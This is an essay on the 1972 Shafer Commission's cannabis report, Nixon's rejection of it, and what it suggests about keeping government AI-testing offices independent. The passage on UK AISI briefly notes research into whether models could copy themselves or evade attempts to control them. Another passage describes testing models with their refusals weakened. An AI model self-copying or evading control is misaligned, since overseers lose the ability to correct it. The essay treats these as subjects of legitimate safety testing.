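# The Shafer Commission's 1972 cannabis report and the independence of government AI evaluation bodies

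## The 1972 commission and today's AI testing bodies

The US Congress created the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse in October 1970 as a temporary body to study cannabis first and then drug abuse in general. It is usually called the Shafer Commission after its chairman, Raymond Shafer, a former governor of Pennsylvania. In March 1972 it recommended ending criminal penalties for possessing cannabis for personal use. President Richard Nixon, who had appointed nine of its thirteen members, rejected the advice.

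The United States and the United Kingdom now each run an office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The testers work for the government, which may not welcome some of their findings. For example, they may find that a model ministers have promoted could substantially help someone build a weapon. The Shafer Commission is a well-documented case of experts giving a president an answer he did not want, and enough time has passed that anyone designing a testing office can see how it ended.

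### The drug law of 1970

The Comprehensive Drug Abuse Prevention and Control Act, which became law on October 27, 1970, created the commission. Part of that law, the Controlled Substances Act, sorted drugs into five classes called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, was for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. The law placed cannabis in Schedule I along with heroin.

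The official who advised placing cannabis in Schedule I regarded the placement as provisional. While the bill was still in a House committee, Congress asked the Department of Health, Education and Welfare where cannabis belonged. Roger Egeberg, the department's assistant secretary for health and scientific affairs, replied on August 14, 1970, in a letter to the committee's chairman, Harley Staggers. The committee printed the letter in its report on the bill, as the United States District Court noted in *NORML v. Bell* (1980), a ruling on a challenge to the cannabis laws. Egeberg wrote that there was "still a considerable void in our knowledge" of the plant. He advised keeping it in Schedule I at least until studies then under way had settled whether its use produced severe dependence. After that, the Attorney General could move it to another schedule but would not have to. The commission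 did not yet exist when Egeberg wrote, so its work cannot have been among those studies, though later accounts often describe the placement as waiting for the commission's report.

Members of Congress disagreed about the drug, and the footnotes to *NORML v. Bell* record some of the dispute. Stanley Yolles, a doctor who testified to the House committee, submitted a chart comparing popular myths about cannabis with the scientific evidence. In the Senate, Thomas Dodd, the sponsor of that chamber's bill, put a medical article on "marijuana psychosis" into the record and argued that the drug could have terrible consequences. Senator Harold Hughes tried unsuccessfully to cut the penalty for possession from one year to six months.

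Outside Congress, cannabis had become a proxy for other fights. Richard Bonnie, who had worked for the commission, recalled about twenty years later in *America's Drug Policy* that the country was then fighting one war in Southeast Asia and another against drugs at home. The two seemed linked, he wrote, because drug use and antiwar protest overlapped and the Nixon administration wanted to suppress both. For the first time, the White House was directing the national response to illicit drugs. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse wrote in its own report that people had used cannabis as an intoxicant in the United States for 75 years but had regarded it as a major problem for less than ten, and that the usual "exaggeration, polarization" and calls for a solution had followed.

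The law gives no reason for setting up a commission, but the idea probably appealed to Congress in 1970 because it let members pass a strict law at once and leave the argument about the evidence to the commission.

### The commission's terms

Section 601 of the act, Public Law 91-513, takes up less than two pages in the copy that GovInfo, the federal government's publishing service, keeps online. It set the commission two jobs. The first was a study of cannabis, and Congress listed what it had to cover:

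- how many people used the drug, who they were, and how many the police arrested and the courts convicted
- how well the existing cannabis laws worked
- the drug's pharmacology, with its immediate and long-term effects on body and mind
- its relationship to aggression and crime
- its relationship to the use of other drugs
- its international control

The second job was a broader inquiry into the causes of drug abuse. For both jobs, Congress wanted more than facts. It expressly ordered the Shafer Commission to produce recommendations as well as findings, and the cannabis report had to include proposals for any legislation needed to carry out its recommendations. This distinction matters for the comparison with AI. A finding is a statement of fact, such as how harmful a drug is or what a model can do, while a recommendation is a statement of what the government should do.

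The president appointed nine of the thirteen members and picked the chairman and vice chairman from among all of them. The presiding officers of the Senate and the House each appointed two members of their own chamber. Each congressional pair had to be split between parties, and no more than five of the president's nine could belong to the same party. Besides Shafer, Nixon chose four medical doctors (Dana Farnsworth, who became vice chairman, Henry Brill, Maurice Seevers and J. Thomas Ungerleider), a law school dean (Charles Galvin), a college president (John Howard), a television producer (Joan Ganz Cooney) and an attorney (Mitchell Ware). The congressional members were Senators Hughes and Jacob Javits and Representatives Tim Lee Carter and Paul Rogers. Hughes had just tried and failed to get the possession penalty halved.

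The commission could hire staff and set their pay without following the civil service rules, and any federal department had to give it information at the chairman's request. A majority of the members could call a meeting even if the chairman did not want one. Congress capped total spending at $1,000,000. A later copy of the *Controlled Substances Act* shows a cap of $4,000,000, which suggests that Congress raised the limit after the work began.

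The commission also had a fixed term. Its cannabis report was due within one year of funds first becoming available, and its final report within two. Because the deadline ran from funding, the cannabis report could appear almost seventeen months after the law passed. Shafer (1972) sent it to the president and Congress on March 22, 1972, under the title *Marihuana: A Signal of Misunderstanding*, with a covering letter that included the sentence "Whatever the facts are we have reported them." The final report, *Drug Use in America: Problem in Perspective*, followed in 1973, and under section 601 the commission ceased to exist sixty days later.

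Section 601 has no rule about removing a member and does not require the president or Congress to reply to either report. It requires reports only to the president and Congress, but in the introduction to its 1972 report, the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse described the law as requiring a report to the president, Congress "and the public."

### What an AI evaluation body does

An AI evaluation body is a government office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Its main subjects are frontier models, the most capable of their time. One common kind of test measures "uplift," the difference a model makes to what people can do. In a simple version, the testers recruit 200 volunteers with no training in computer security and ask each of them to break into a practice network built for the purpose. Half may use an ordinary search engine. The other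 half get the search engine and the model. If 5 of the first hundred succeed and 40 of the second, the model has raised the success rate by 35 percentage points, and the testers have a finding. (The numbers here are made up.)

The meaning of the headline figure depends a good deal on details it doesn't show, such as how long the volunteers had and how closely the practice network resembled a real one. Safeguards also affect the result. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test on the public version may measure how well the refusals hold up rather than what the model could do if someone got around them. To measure that capability, testers need a version with the refusals weakened or removed, and if the model's inner workings are private, only the developer can easily supply one.

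The American testing body has had three names. It began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at President Donald Trump's direction, announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. Its present mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes unclassified testing for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, recently including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.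 Testing is only part of the mandate, which also includes serving as the industry's main point of contact in the government and helping to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Access to unreleased American models depends on voluntary agreements. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISSI also writes guidance on testing methods, including a draft on uplift tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating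 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The small office receives $10 million a year and, after a run of departures, had only an acting director in November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Its British counterpart, UK AISI, is larger and sits closer to the head of government. It too started as an AI Safety Institute, but the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more weight on security risks, as techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) explains. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, roughly eight times what CAISSI gets, and more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before and after release. Some of their research questions are close to the uplift test above, such as how much AI systems can assist with cyberattacks. Others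 concern the models' own conduct, such as whether a model could copy itself without human help or evade attempts to control it. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the transfer alongside responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector. The institute already had close ties to the prime minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*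 (2026).

### What a government can do with an unwelcome finding

In this invented case, a testing body finds that a model due for release in a month lets untrained people break into a water company's control system. The body recommends delaying the release until the developer has repaired the safeguards. The government's response, described below, is also invented.

The government may accept both the testers' finding and their recommendation, in which case the minister announces that the testers are right and asks the company to hold the model back. It may also accept only the finding. The minister then agrees that the model can do what they reported but declines to ask for a delay, perhaps because a rival's model with the same ability is already on sale.

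Rejection means that a government openly declines to follow a published finding or recommendation. Here the minister states that real water companies have defenses that the practice system lacked, that the test therefore overstates the danger, and that the release will go ahead. She may be wrong, but the report and her answer are both public, so a legislator or a water company's engineers can compare them. Nixon's response in 1972 was a rejection in this sense.

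A government that ignores a finding gives its critics less to dispute. If the testing body posts the report on its website, no minister mentions it, and the model comes out on schedule, critics have no official reasoning to check.

Suppression happens earlier, when the government prevents a finding from being made, completed or published. The department might tell the testers to stop after the first alarming results, or it might label the finished report a draft and never release it. This is probably the hardest response to detect, because outsiders can't tell a suppressed report from a test that never took place.

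Retaliation means punishing the body or its members for their findings, through dismissal, budget cuts or reorganization. For example, a month after the water report comes out, the government might dismiss the director and move the testing team into an office that promotes technology exports. Motive would be difficult to prove, since governments often reorganize offices for routine reasons. Whoever runs the next test will remember what happened and may soften a conclusion without being asked.

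These responses can overlap, since a government that publicly rejects a report may go on to cut its authors' budget. Rejection is less objectionable than suppression or retaliation, because an elected government has to weigh things that testers do not measure and is entitled to decide against their advice. Suppression and retaliation interfere with the supply of findings that everyone else needs to judge the government.

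Two questions remain. The first is how to secure the independence of a testing body inside a government. This depends on who appoints the evaluators, who decides whether their findings are published, how easily the government can remove them or cut their funding, and whether it is legally required to respond to their findings within a set time and give reasons. The second is what the evaluators should do when they have a finding that their government does not want to hear.

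## What the commission found, what it recommended and how Nixon answered

The Shafer Commission's funding became available on March 22, 1971, a year to the day before Shafer delivered the cannabis report. Over that year, according to the report's introduction, the commission ordered more than 50 research projects, ranging from a study of the drug's effects on people to a field survey of how police enforced the cannabis laws in six metropolitan areas. Its hearings filled thousands of pages of transcript. Some other countries had known the drug for centuries, so the commission also observed its use first hand in India, Greece, Jamaica, Afghanistan and North Africa. It put the technical studies in a separate appendix so that general readers could follow the main report.

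Much of this research dealt with opinion rather than pharmacology. The National Survey asked people across the country what they believed about cannabis and whether they had used it. Other surveys collected the views of district attorneys, judges, probation officers, clinicians, university health officials and the staff of free clinics.

From the National Survey, the commission estimated that about 24 million Americans over the age of 11 had used cannabis at least once. That was 15% of adults and 14% of 12-to-17-year-olds, according to Iowa Medical Marijuana's online copy of the report's second chapter. *Main points of marijuana report*, a March 1972 news digest from the N.Z. Press Association, puts the number who used it several times a day at about 500,000, or roughly one in fifty of those who had ever tried it.

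### Dependence, health, crime and other drugs

In its main report, the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse wrote that cannabis "does not lead to physical dependence" and that people who suddenly stop after long, heavy use do not go through the torturous withdrawal that the public associated with heroin. The commission did think that heavy, long-term users might become psychologically dependent. Its summary of effects by pattern of use lists little or no psychological dependence among people who experimented with the drug or used it occasionally, and a moderate degree among moderate users, which increased the longer they used it. The technical appendix is more guarded. In *Effects of Long-Term Cannabis Use*, the commission ruled out "severe" physical dependence and "prominent" withdrawal symptoms after very heavy use, which leaves room for mild ones. Most people would have read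 the main report's wording instead, which does not allow for even mild physical dependence.

The commission's health findings, as reported by the N.Z. Press Association, were mostly reassuring about occasional use. The commission knew of no conclusive evidence that cannabis damaged the body, and of no proven death from cannabis alone, even at very high doses. It found little proven danger of physical or psychological harm from experimental or intermittent use. People who were high did simple or familiar tasks nearly as well as usual but did poorly on complex, unfamiliar ones. In rare cases the drug caused anxiety and panic, or psychosis in predisposed people. The commission said the real risk came from heavy, long-term use.

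The commission also concluded that the weight of the evidence was against cannabis as a cause of violence and that, if anything, the drug inhibited aggression. Some users did commit crimes more often than non-users, but the commission attributed this to the sort of people they were and expected them to have a higher crime rate even without cannabis. That explanation is plausible, but it depends on a judgment about what those users would have done without the drug, which a survey cannot measure. The commission also heard police officers testify about crimes that people committed while high. Mitchell Ware, one of Nixon's appointees, called some of this testimony anecdotal and saw no conclusive evidence to support it.

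Many people feared that cannabis led its users to heroin. The commission found that the overwhelming majority of cannabis users never went on to other drugs, that only 4% of current users had tried heroin, and that tobacco and alcohol were more closely associated with other drug use than cannabis was. The 4% figure refutes the idea that most users were on their way to heroin, but a survey of current users misses anyone who tries heroin later and can't show whether cannabis influenced those who already have.

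### Did the commission find cannabis "benign"?

The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse wrote that cannabis was "not an innocuous drug" and warned against complacency, so the common one-word summary of its report, "benign," is wrong. One reason for its caution was that, as it admitted in the chapter on policy, "we still know very little about the effects of long term, heavy use." The commission also thought that a minor public health concern could become a major one if the drug became readily available and more people tried it.

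NORML, a group that lobbies for looser cannabis laws, left out the commission's warning in its release for the report's thirtieth anniversary, *30 Years After Nixon's Marijuana Commission Advocated Decriminalization* (2002). The release accurately quoted the commission's statement that neither the user nor the drug was a danger to public safety. NORML's article for the fiftieth anniversary, *50 Years Ago, Congress' Own Expert Commission Demanded They Repeal Marijuana Prohibition* (2022), is fairer and acknowledges that the commission did not think the drug altogether harmless.

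A more accurate summary of the commission's findings is that cannabis, at 1972 levels of use, did little proven harm to the great majority of users, and that nobody yet knew enough about its effects on heavy users. People often leave out the condition about levels of use, but the commission's recommendations make little sense without it.

### Why it wanted to discourage use

The commission considered four attitudes that society could take toward cannabis: approve of it, try to eliminate it, discourage it, or stay neutral. It quickly dismissed approval, reasoning that official encouragement would draw in people who would not otherwise have used the drug, and that some of them would use it heavily. It gave the example of tobacco, where the growing medical consensus about the dangers did little to change attitudes as long as government, advertisers and other institutions in effect approved of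 smoking. Attitudes changed only after the Surgeon General's report of 1964.

The commission drew on the enforcement survey to argue against elimination. Only 11% of cannabis arrests came from active investigation, and most of those involved sales. Most of the others happened by chance, when an officer came across someone in a car or a park, or a neighbor telephoned. Police, prosecutors or courts then dropped the cases of about half the adults and 70% of the juveniles. Fewer than 6% of those caught were incarcerated, very few of them for small amounts meant for personal use. In practice, officials had already stopped trying to eliminate the drug and were trying to contain it. A serious attempt at elimination would have required far more police, and the commission did not think the drug warranted the effort.

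That left discouragement or neutrality, and the commission found the choice difficult. It listed five considerations in favor of discouragement and said that none was conclusive by itself. Cannabis might be a fad that would fade if the law did not give it a permanent place, and the commission said it would prefer this. The science on heavy use was unsettled. Social values were changing, and a sudden switch to neutrality would have disrupted attitudes on much more than cannabis. Most people also disapproved of cannabis use. In the National Survey, 64% of adults agreed that using the drug was "morally offensive," compared with 40% for alcohol. Fifth, the commission addressed the objection that a free society should not steer private habits at all. It replied that the government encourages marriage through the tax system without forcing anyone to marry, and that society could likewise have a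 preference about cannabis as long as it was careful about the means.

Two of these five considerations, the moral survey and the worry about changing values, do not concern the drug's effects on people. The commission knew that much of the public's opinion came from misinformation but still gave that opinion weight. A panel that considered only medical evidence could not have taken public opinion into account.

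### The law it proposed

After choosing to discourage cannabis use, the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse considered total prohibition, regulated legal sale, and an intermediate scheme it called partial prohibition. It rejected legal sale, writing that this would "institutionalize availability" of a drug with uncertain long-term effects and perhaps only a passing appeal. Campaigners for legalization often cite the commission despite this.

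Under partial prohibition, using cannabis privately would not be an offense, but supplying it for profit would still be a crime. Most of the commission's detailed recommendations were for the states, because federal agencies already left personal possession largely to them. The table shows what the recommendations for state law would have meant in practice.

| Conduct | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
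| Possessing up to an ounce for personal use | No offense | No offense, but police could seize the drug |
| Possessing more than an ounce for personal use | No offense | Criminal offense, $100 fine |
| Using it | No offense | Criminal offense, $100 fine |
| Giving away a small amount, or sharing it at cost | No offense | Criminal offense, $100 fine |
| Selling for profit, or possessing with intent to sell | Felony | Felony |

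Growing the plant would also have remained a felony. Disorderly conduct while high in public could have brought up to 60 days in jail. Driving under the influence could have brought up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,000 and a license suspension of up to 180 days. Intoxication would not have been a defense to another crime.

The seizure rule would have made cannabis in public "contraband," which police could take and destroy without charging the owner, leaving the user with no criminal record. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse wanted the rule partly to take supplies off the market and partly to signal that society still disapproved.

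The commission treated sharing like possession because most people got the drug that way. Among National Survey respondents who had used cannabis, 61% of adults and 76% of young people had received their first supply as a gift, and only 4% and 8% had bought it. Congress had already recognized in the 1970 act that a student who passes a friend a cigarette or two is not a dealer. Of the prosecutors the commission surveyed, 56% thought the existing law deterred such sharing minimally or not at all.

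The commission's second report, *Drug Use in America*, indexes the first report's recommendations, some of which called for stricter enforcement. The commission wanted more surveillance at the borders, a program to eradicate the crop, and an inexpensive test to detect cannabis in the blood, breath or urine of anyone suspected of being intoxicated. It also wanted more research into medical uses. It asked the twelve states that still classed cannabis as a narcotic to stop, because the label led the public to associate it with heroin. The index lists no recommendation to move cannabis out of Schedule I of the federal drug law.

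### Unanimous on one point

The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse was of the "unanimous opinion" that cannabis use was "not such a grave problem" that people who smoked the drug, or possessed it in order to smoke it, should face criminal procedures. All thirteen members agreed on this, but five entered reservations about the scheme built around it, in a footnote that runs over six pages and was printed with the recommendations. Campaigners often describe the recommendation as unanimous, though the commission used the word for the narrower point about criminal procedures.

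Three of the five wanted something stricter. Representatives Paul Rogers and Tim Lee Carter thought seizure too weak a sign of disapproval and proposed a civil fine for possessing any amount, even at home. An officer would issue a summons, and the offense would not go on a police record or count against job applicants. They would exempt sharing only if no money changed hands. Ware agreed with them, though he was open to intensive drug education instead of a fine. He insisted that the reasoning applied only to cannabis, and he objected to using any drug, including alcohol, to get intoxicated.

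Senators Harold Hughes and Jacob Javits, by contrast, wanted to loosen the law further. They would have dropped the contraband rule, exempted all sharing and sales without profit, and let people carry a reasonable amount in public. Their best argument was that if private use is acceptable, the law has to let people get the drug home. A man who bought an ounce and a half on a street corner would be a criminal until he stepped inside his home.

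The commission was therefore unanimous only on ending criminal penalties for private users. Its own later description of the thirteen members as "in basic agreement" is about right. All four members of Congress had reservations, as did Ware, but Nixon's other eight appointees signed the report as it stood.

### Telling findings from recommendations

The footnote is also good evidence that findings do not determine recommendations. Five commissioners read the same surveys, heard the same witnesses and did not dispute the main results, but three wanted a fine for keeping cannabis at home and two wanted to let people carry it in public.

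The commission criticized a "disturbing tendency" in the debate to assume that a given statement about the drug's effects requires a particular law. Its chairman, Shafer, was less careful in his covering letter. He wrote, "Wherever the facts have logically led us, we have followed," as though the facts alone had led to the recommendations.

One way to tell the report's findings from its recommendations is to ask whether a reader who accepted all the evidence, but had different values, could still reject the sentence. Someone who thinks intoxication is wrong in itself would have to accept the finding that 4% of current users had tried heroin, if the survey was sound. She would also have to accept the finding that the weight of the evidence was against cannabis as a cause of violence, though she might want to see the studies first. She could reject the recommendation to make private possession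 no offense, and someone with the opposite values could reject the recommendation to discourage use.

The commission also found no conclusive evidence that cannabis damages the body. This finding describes the state of the research in 1972, but it is easy to misreport as the much larger claim that "cannabis does no damage."

Other sentences are harder to place. In its final comment, the commission called it "socially self-defeating" to discourage use by making possession a crime. This has the form of a finding, since one could in principle check whether a policy achieves its aim. But the evidence was thin. The enforcement survey showed that police enforced the law haphazardly and that few offenders went to jail. It didn't show how many more people would have used cannabis if the law had allowed it, and calling a penalty self-defeating requires at least a rough idea of that number. The sentence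 is best read as a prediction that the commission had some reason to believe.

In the same passage the commission judged existing policy to be "out of proportion to the individual and social harm" from using the drug. This is probably the most important sentence in the report, and it mixes fact with value judgment. Researchers can count the users who came to harm and the people who were arrested and punished, but there is no common unit for a panic attack and a criminal record, so whoever compares them must decide how much each one matters. Someone who thinks intoxication is wrong would count more harm on the drug's side. The same problem arises whenever someone claims that a law does more harm than the drug it forbids. Research can settle the claim if it concerns a single quantity, such as deaths, but a claim about harm in general contains a value judgment, however many figures accompany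 it.

In a sentence that NORML quotes and that comes closer to a recommendation, the commission wrote that the drug's actual and potential harm was "not great enough to justify intrusion by the criminal law into private behavior." Evidence can show how much harm the drug does, but how much harm justifies arresting someone in his own home is a question of political principle, on which the commission's doctors had no more authority than the president did.

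### Nixon's answer

Nixon met Shafer in the Oval Office late in the afternoon of March 21, 1972, the day before the date on the covering letter. A subject log of the White House tapes from the Nixon Library (2024) lists the topics of the conversation but not the words. Shafer stayed for 33 minutes, along with John Ehrlichman, the president's chief adviser on domestic policy, and Ehrlichman's aide Egil Krogh. They talked about the coming election for about nine minutes and about the report for much of the rest. The log has entries for the discouragement policy, penalties, decriminalization of possession, the comparison with heroin and alcohol, and the "myths" behind the federal cannabis law of 1937. Nixon and Ehrlichman kept discussing the report after Shafer left.

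Nixon answered publicly at a news conference on March 24. He said that he had read the report and that it deserved consideration, but that he disagreed with one aspect of it. He still opposed legalizing cannabis, by which he meant possession and use as well as sale. CounterPunch's *Comes Now the Ghost of "Decrim"* (2006) quotes him explaining that he did not believe effective criminal justice could rest on the idea that something was "half legal and half illegal."

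Nixon said in public that he had read the report, and the chairman had taken him through its main points in person three days earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the story, which NORML told in 2002, that he refused to read it. He may have exaggerated, and no one can now establish how much he read. The evidence does support the view that he had already made up his mind, since he had announced in May 1971 that he would not follow a recommendation to legalize.

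Nixon objected to the recommendation, but in that answer he did not dispute the commission's findings on dependence, violence, health or heroin. In 1971 he had said that legalization would start more young people on the road to hard drugs, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's finding that most users never went on to them. Instead of attacking that finding, he made an argument about law enforcement. He was franker in private. Ganjapreneur's *Secret Nixon Recordings Reveal He Knew Cannabis Was Not Particularly Dangerous*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that a White House tape from March 1973 recorded him telling aides that he knew nothing about cannabis except that it was "not particularly dangerous," but that legalizing it would be "the wrong signal at this time." He seems to have been fairly close to his commission's view of the danger. Both also thought that the law sent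 a signal, though the commission believed that seizing the drug would be enough to send it.

Nixon's argument identified a real problem. Under partial prohibition, a person could lawfully smoke cannabis that almost nobody could lawfully sell him. Hughes and Javits had made much the same complaint, but they wanted to fix the problem by loosening the rules, while Nixon wanted to keep everything illegal. The arrangement was also less strange than he made it sound. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse pointed out that federal alcohol prohibition had banned sale without penalizing personal possession. Congress did the same when it brought LSD, barbiturates and amphetamines under control in 1965, and added a penalty for possession only in 1968. Nixon could have replied that alcohol prohibition was a poor model to follow. He would still have been arguing about how well a law works,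 which was within his competence, rather than about pharmacology.

### The same distinction in a report on an AI model

An AI evaluation body likewise produces both findings and recommendations. Suppose its testers give a new model 20 known software flaws and it writes working attacks for 12 of them. "The model can write working attacks for flaws of this kind" is a finding, and a minister who favors the release and a campaigner who opposes it both have to accept it unless they can fault the test. "The model should not be released" is a recommendation, which depends partly on things outside the test, such as how many defenders would use the same ability to repair the flaws first.

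Negative results need the same care as the commission's statement about bodily damage. If testers spend two weeks trying to get past a model's safeguards and fail, they have shown only that their team did not succeed in that time. Calling the safeguards secure is a much stronger claim, which a better team might disprove in an afternoon.

AI evaluation raises the same hard cases. "The safeguards are inadequate," like "out of proportion," combines a measurement with a standard that somebody has to choose. With AI, though, a government can choose the standard beforehand. If it has declared that safeguards must hold out for 40 hours against skilled attackers, and they last for six, then "the safeguards fail the standard" is a factual finding. The standard still involves a value judgment, but the government made that judgment publicly before anyone knew which company's model would fall short.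 The Shafer Commission had no such standard for how much harm justifies a criminal law, so it had to supply its own.

Separating findings from recommendations also makes the government's reply easier to interpret. If testers write only that a model is "too dangerous to release," a minister can disagree without revealing whether she doubts the test or thinks the benefits are worth the risk. If they report the 12 attacks in one sentence and advise delay in another, a legislator can ask her about each.

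## Who appoints the evaluators

A legislator can question a minister about the 12 attacks only if the testers reported them. Governments usually choose their own testers, and a government that would rather not hear about the attacks may choose people who will play them down.

Evaluators have independence of appointment when the people who choose them are not the people their findings might embarrass. Anyone can check this by reading the law that set up the body. Evaluators have independence of judgment when they would report the same finding whatever their appointer wanted to hear. This is harder to check, because outsiders have to infer from the evaluators' conduct what they would have done in other circumstances. A body can have either kind without the other. Federal judges regularly rule against the president who appointed them, and an auditor whom no politician chose may still slant a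 report to please a client.

### The case against executive appointment

People who distrust government panels often argue roughly as follows:

1. A president appoints people who agree with him.
2. People who agree with him reach findings that he likes.
3. Therefore a body that he appoints cannot be independent.

The claim that presidential appointees cannot reach an unwelcome finding is true only if presidents always pick allies and allies always reach agreeable findings. Neither is the case, since presidents sometimes misjudge people, and appointees may change their minds after studying a subject for a year. A more careful claim is that presidents tend to pick allies and allies tend to reach agreeable findings, so executive appointment makes an unwelcome finding less likely. A single counterexample refutes the strict claim but is only weak evidence against the careful one.

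The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Suppose a president picks nine people who already share his view of a drug, and after an honest inquiry all nine still hold it. They would have written the same report under a president who disagreed with them, so their judgment was independent. The fault is in how they were selected, and protecting them from pressure would not correct it. Someone other than the president would have to choose at least some of the members.

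### Nixon's nine

The 1970 law allowed no more than five of Nixon's nine appointees to belong to one party. He could still look for conservatives in both parties, and the White House seems to have believed it had found some. Shafer was a former prosecutor and former Republican governor.

When Nixon met with Shafer on September 9, 1971, they discussed the press reaction to the commission's members. The Nixon Library's topic log of the meeting (2024) lists "age, political outlook" under that subject. The log does not quote the conversation, but the complaint was probably that the members were too old and too conservative.

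Better evidence of what the White House expected comes from a conversation on March 21, 1972, the day Shafer presented the cannabis report to Nixon. In the transcript in NORML's *Richard Nixon On Pot* (2007), John Ehrlichman, the president's domestic policy adviser, calls it "a lousy report" and says he will never understand what went on in the commission. He was puzzled because one member, a man from Rockford, was a "rock-ribbed conservative." Nixon identified him as John Howard, the college president.

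The premise that presidents appoint allies fits this case fairly well, at least for Howard, but the premise that allies reach agreeable findings does not. Howard was one of the eight Nixon appointees who signed the report without reservations. Nixon's nine appointees were a majority of the thirteen members, so they could have outvoted the four from Congress and given him the report he wanted. All nine were still on the commission in March 1973, when Nixon received them in the Oval Office with a photographer present, as the Nixon Library's *Tape Subject Log* records.

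### What Nixon told Shafer

President Nixon made his opinion public early on. On May 1, 1971, less than six weeks after the commission's funding became available, he said at a news conference in San Clemente, California, that he would not follow a recommendation to legalize cannabis. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that the president was especially pleased with his answers on "dope" and the demonstrators (Nixon Library, *May 1, 1971*). A month later Nixon told reporters that he saw "no social or moral justification whatever" for legalization (transcript, The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1971). He telephoned Attorney General John Mitchell that night, and the call log includes an entry for his earlier statement in California (Miller Center, *Secret White House Tapes*).

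On the morning of May 26, 1971, Nixon told Haldeman that he wanted a "goddamn strong statement about marijuana." This is the best-known line from the tapes, and later accounts often misreport it as an order to Shafer about the commission's report. Nixon wanted the statement from the Domestic Council, the White House body that coordinated domestic policy, as even the transcription in CounterPunch shows. The log in the Nixon Library's *White House Tapes of the Nixon Administration, 1971-1973* (2019) lists the council under the same heading and does not mention the commission. The exchange ended within five minutes, before Henry Kissinger came in to discuss foreign affairs, and Nixon spent part of it blaming Jews and psychiatrists for the legalization campaign. The tape is good evidence of how strongly he felt and of his prejudices, but it does not show him pressuring the commission.

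Shafer met Nixon in the Oval Office on September 9 for 31 minutes. Egil Krogh, Ehrlichman's aide, and Jerome Jaffe, who ran the White House's new office on drug abuse, were there for most of the meeting. In NORML's transcription, Nixon warned that the commission must not look like "a bunch of do-gooders" whose report would "run counter to" what Congress felt and what the White House was planning. In CounterPunch's, he also said that such a report would make the commission "look bad as hell," and told Shafer, "Keep your commission in line." Both transcriptions come from critics of the cannabis laws and leave words out, but they agree on the main warning.

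CounterPunch also quotes Nixon asking for a report "totally oblivious to some obvious differences between marijuana and other drugs." He did not want the commission to go into penalties either, though he said he would prefer uniform ones. (They were far from uniform. The official log of the meeting has entries for a six-year term in Texas and a 99-year maximum in North Dakota.)

It was more improper to ask the chairman to ignore obvious differences between drugs than to tell him that Congress would never accept a proposal. The president was asking him to leave out a finding because it was inconvenient, whereas a warning about Congress is political advice about a recommendation, which a chairman may find useful.

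Shafer gave Nixon some reassurance. When Krogh asked whether the commission might endorse legalization, Shafer said it was "staying away from" that and he hoped for unanimity. He said at least one of "the opposition" wanted to take over, but the commission had prevented it. He may have meant Senator Harold Hughes, the Democrat who wanted looser laws, since Hughes had come up minutes earlier when Krogh briefed the president.

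The report rejected legal sale, which was consistent with what Shafer had told Krogh. The commission ignored Nixon's other requests. It asked states to stop classing cannabis with narcotics such as heroin, and it proposed detailed penalties. The commission gave its own reasons for rejecting legal sale, and by September Shafer may have been describing a position the members already held. Still, nobody can rule out that White House pressure kept the recommendation more moderate than it would otherwise have been, which weakens the case for citing the report as proof of complete independence.

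Shafer may also have wanted a judgeship from Nixon. The Nixon Library log lists a newspaper column about "Shafer and Judgeship," and Nixon and Shafer talked about judicial appointments after Krogh and Jaffe left. Shortly after five that afternoon, Nixon and Haldeman discussed Shafer in connection with a seat on a federal appeals court. The log also lists Shafer's support in 1968 for Nelson Rockefeller, Nixon's rival for the Republican nomination.

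Common Sense for Drug Policy's *The Former Governor Delivered An Honest, Thorough Report* implies that Shafer lost the judgeship because of what his commission wrote. The log shows only that the White House was discussing a judgeship for him six months before the report, and that Nixon had another possible reason to pass him over. Still, if Shafer hoped to become a judge, he had more to lose than any other member by displeasing the president. An executive who appoints evaluators can influence them through their next job as well as their current one, and a law that governs only how people join a body doesn't prevent this.

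### Why the commission disagreed with him

The commission had money for its own research. Nixon told Shafer that people who started with cannabis were likely to move on to other drugs, though he conceded that many experts disagreed. Without a research budget, the members could have done little more than choose which experts to believe. Instead, they had the National Survey, which found that 4% of current cannabis users had tried heroin. A member who privately shared Nixon's view would have had to reconcile it with that figure.

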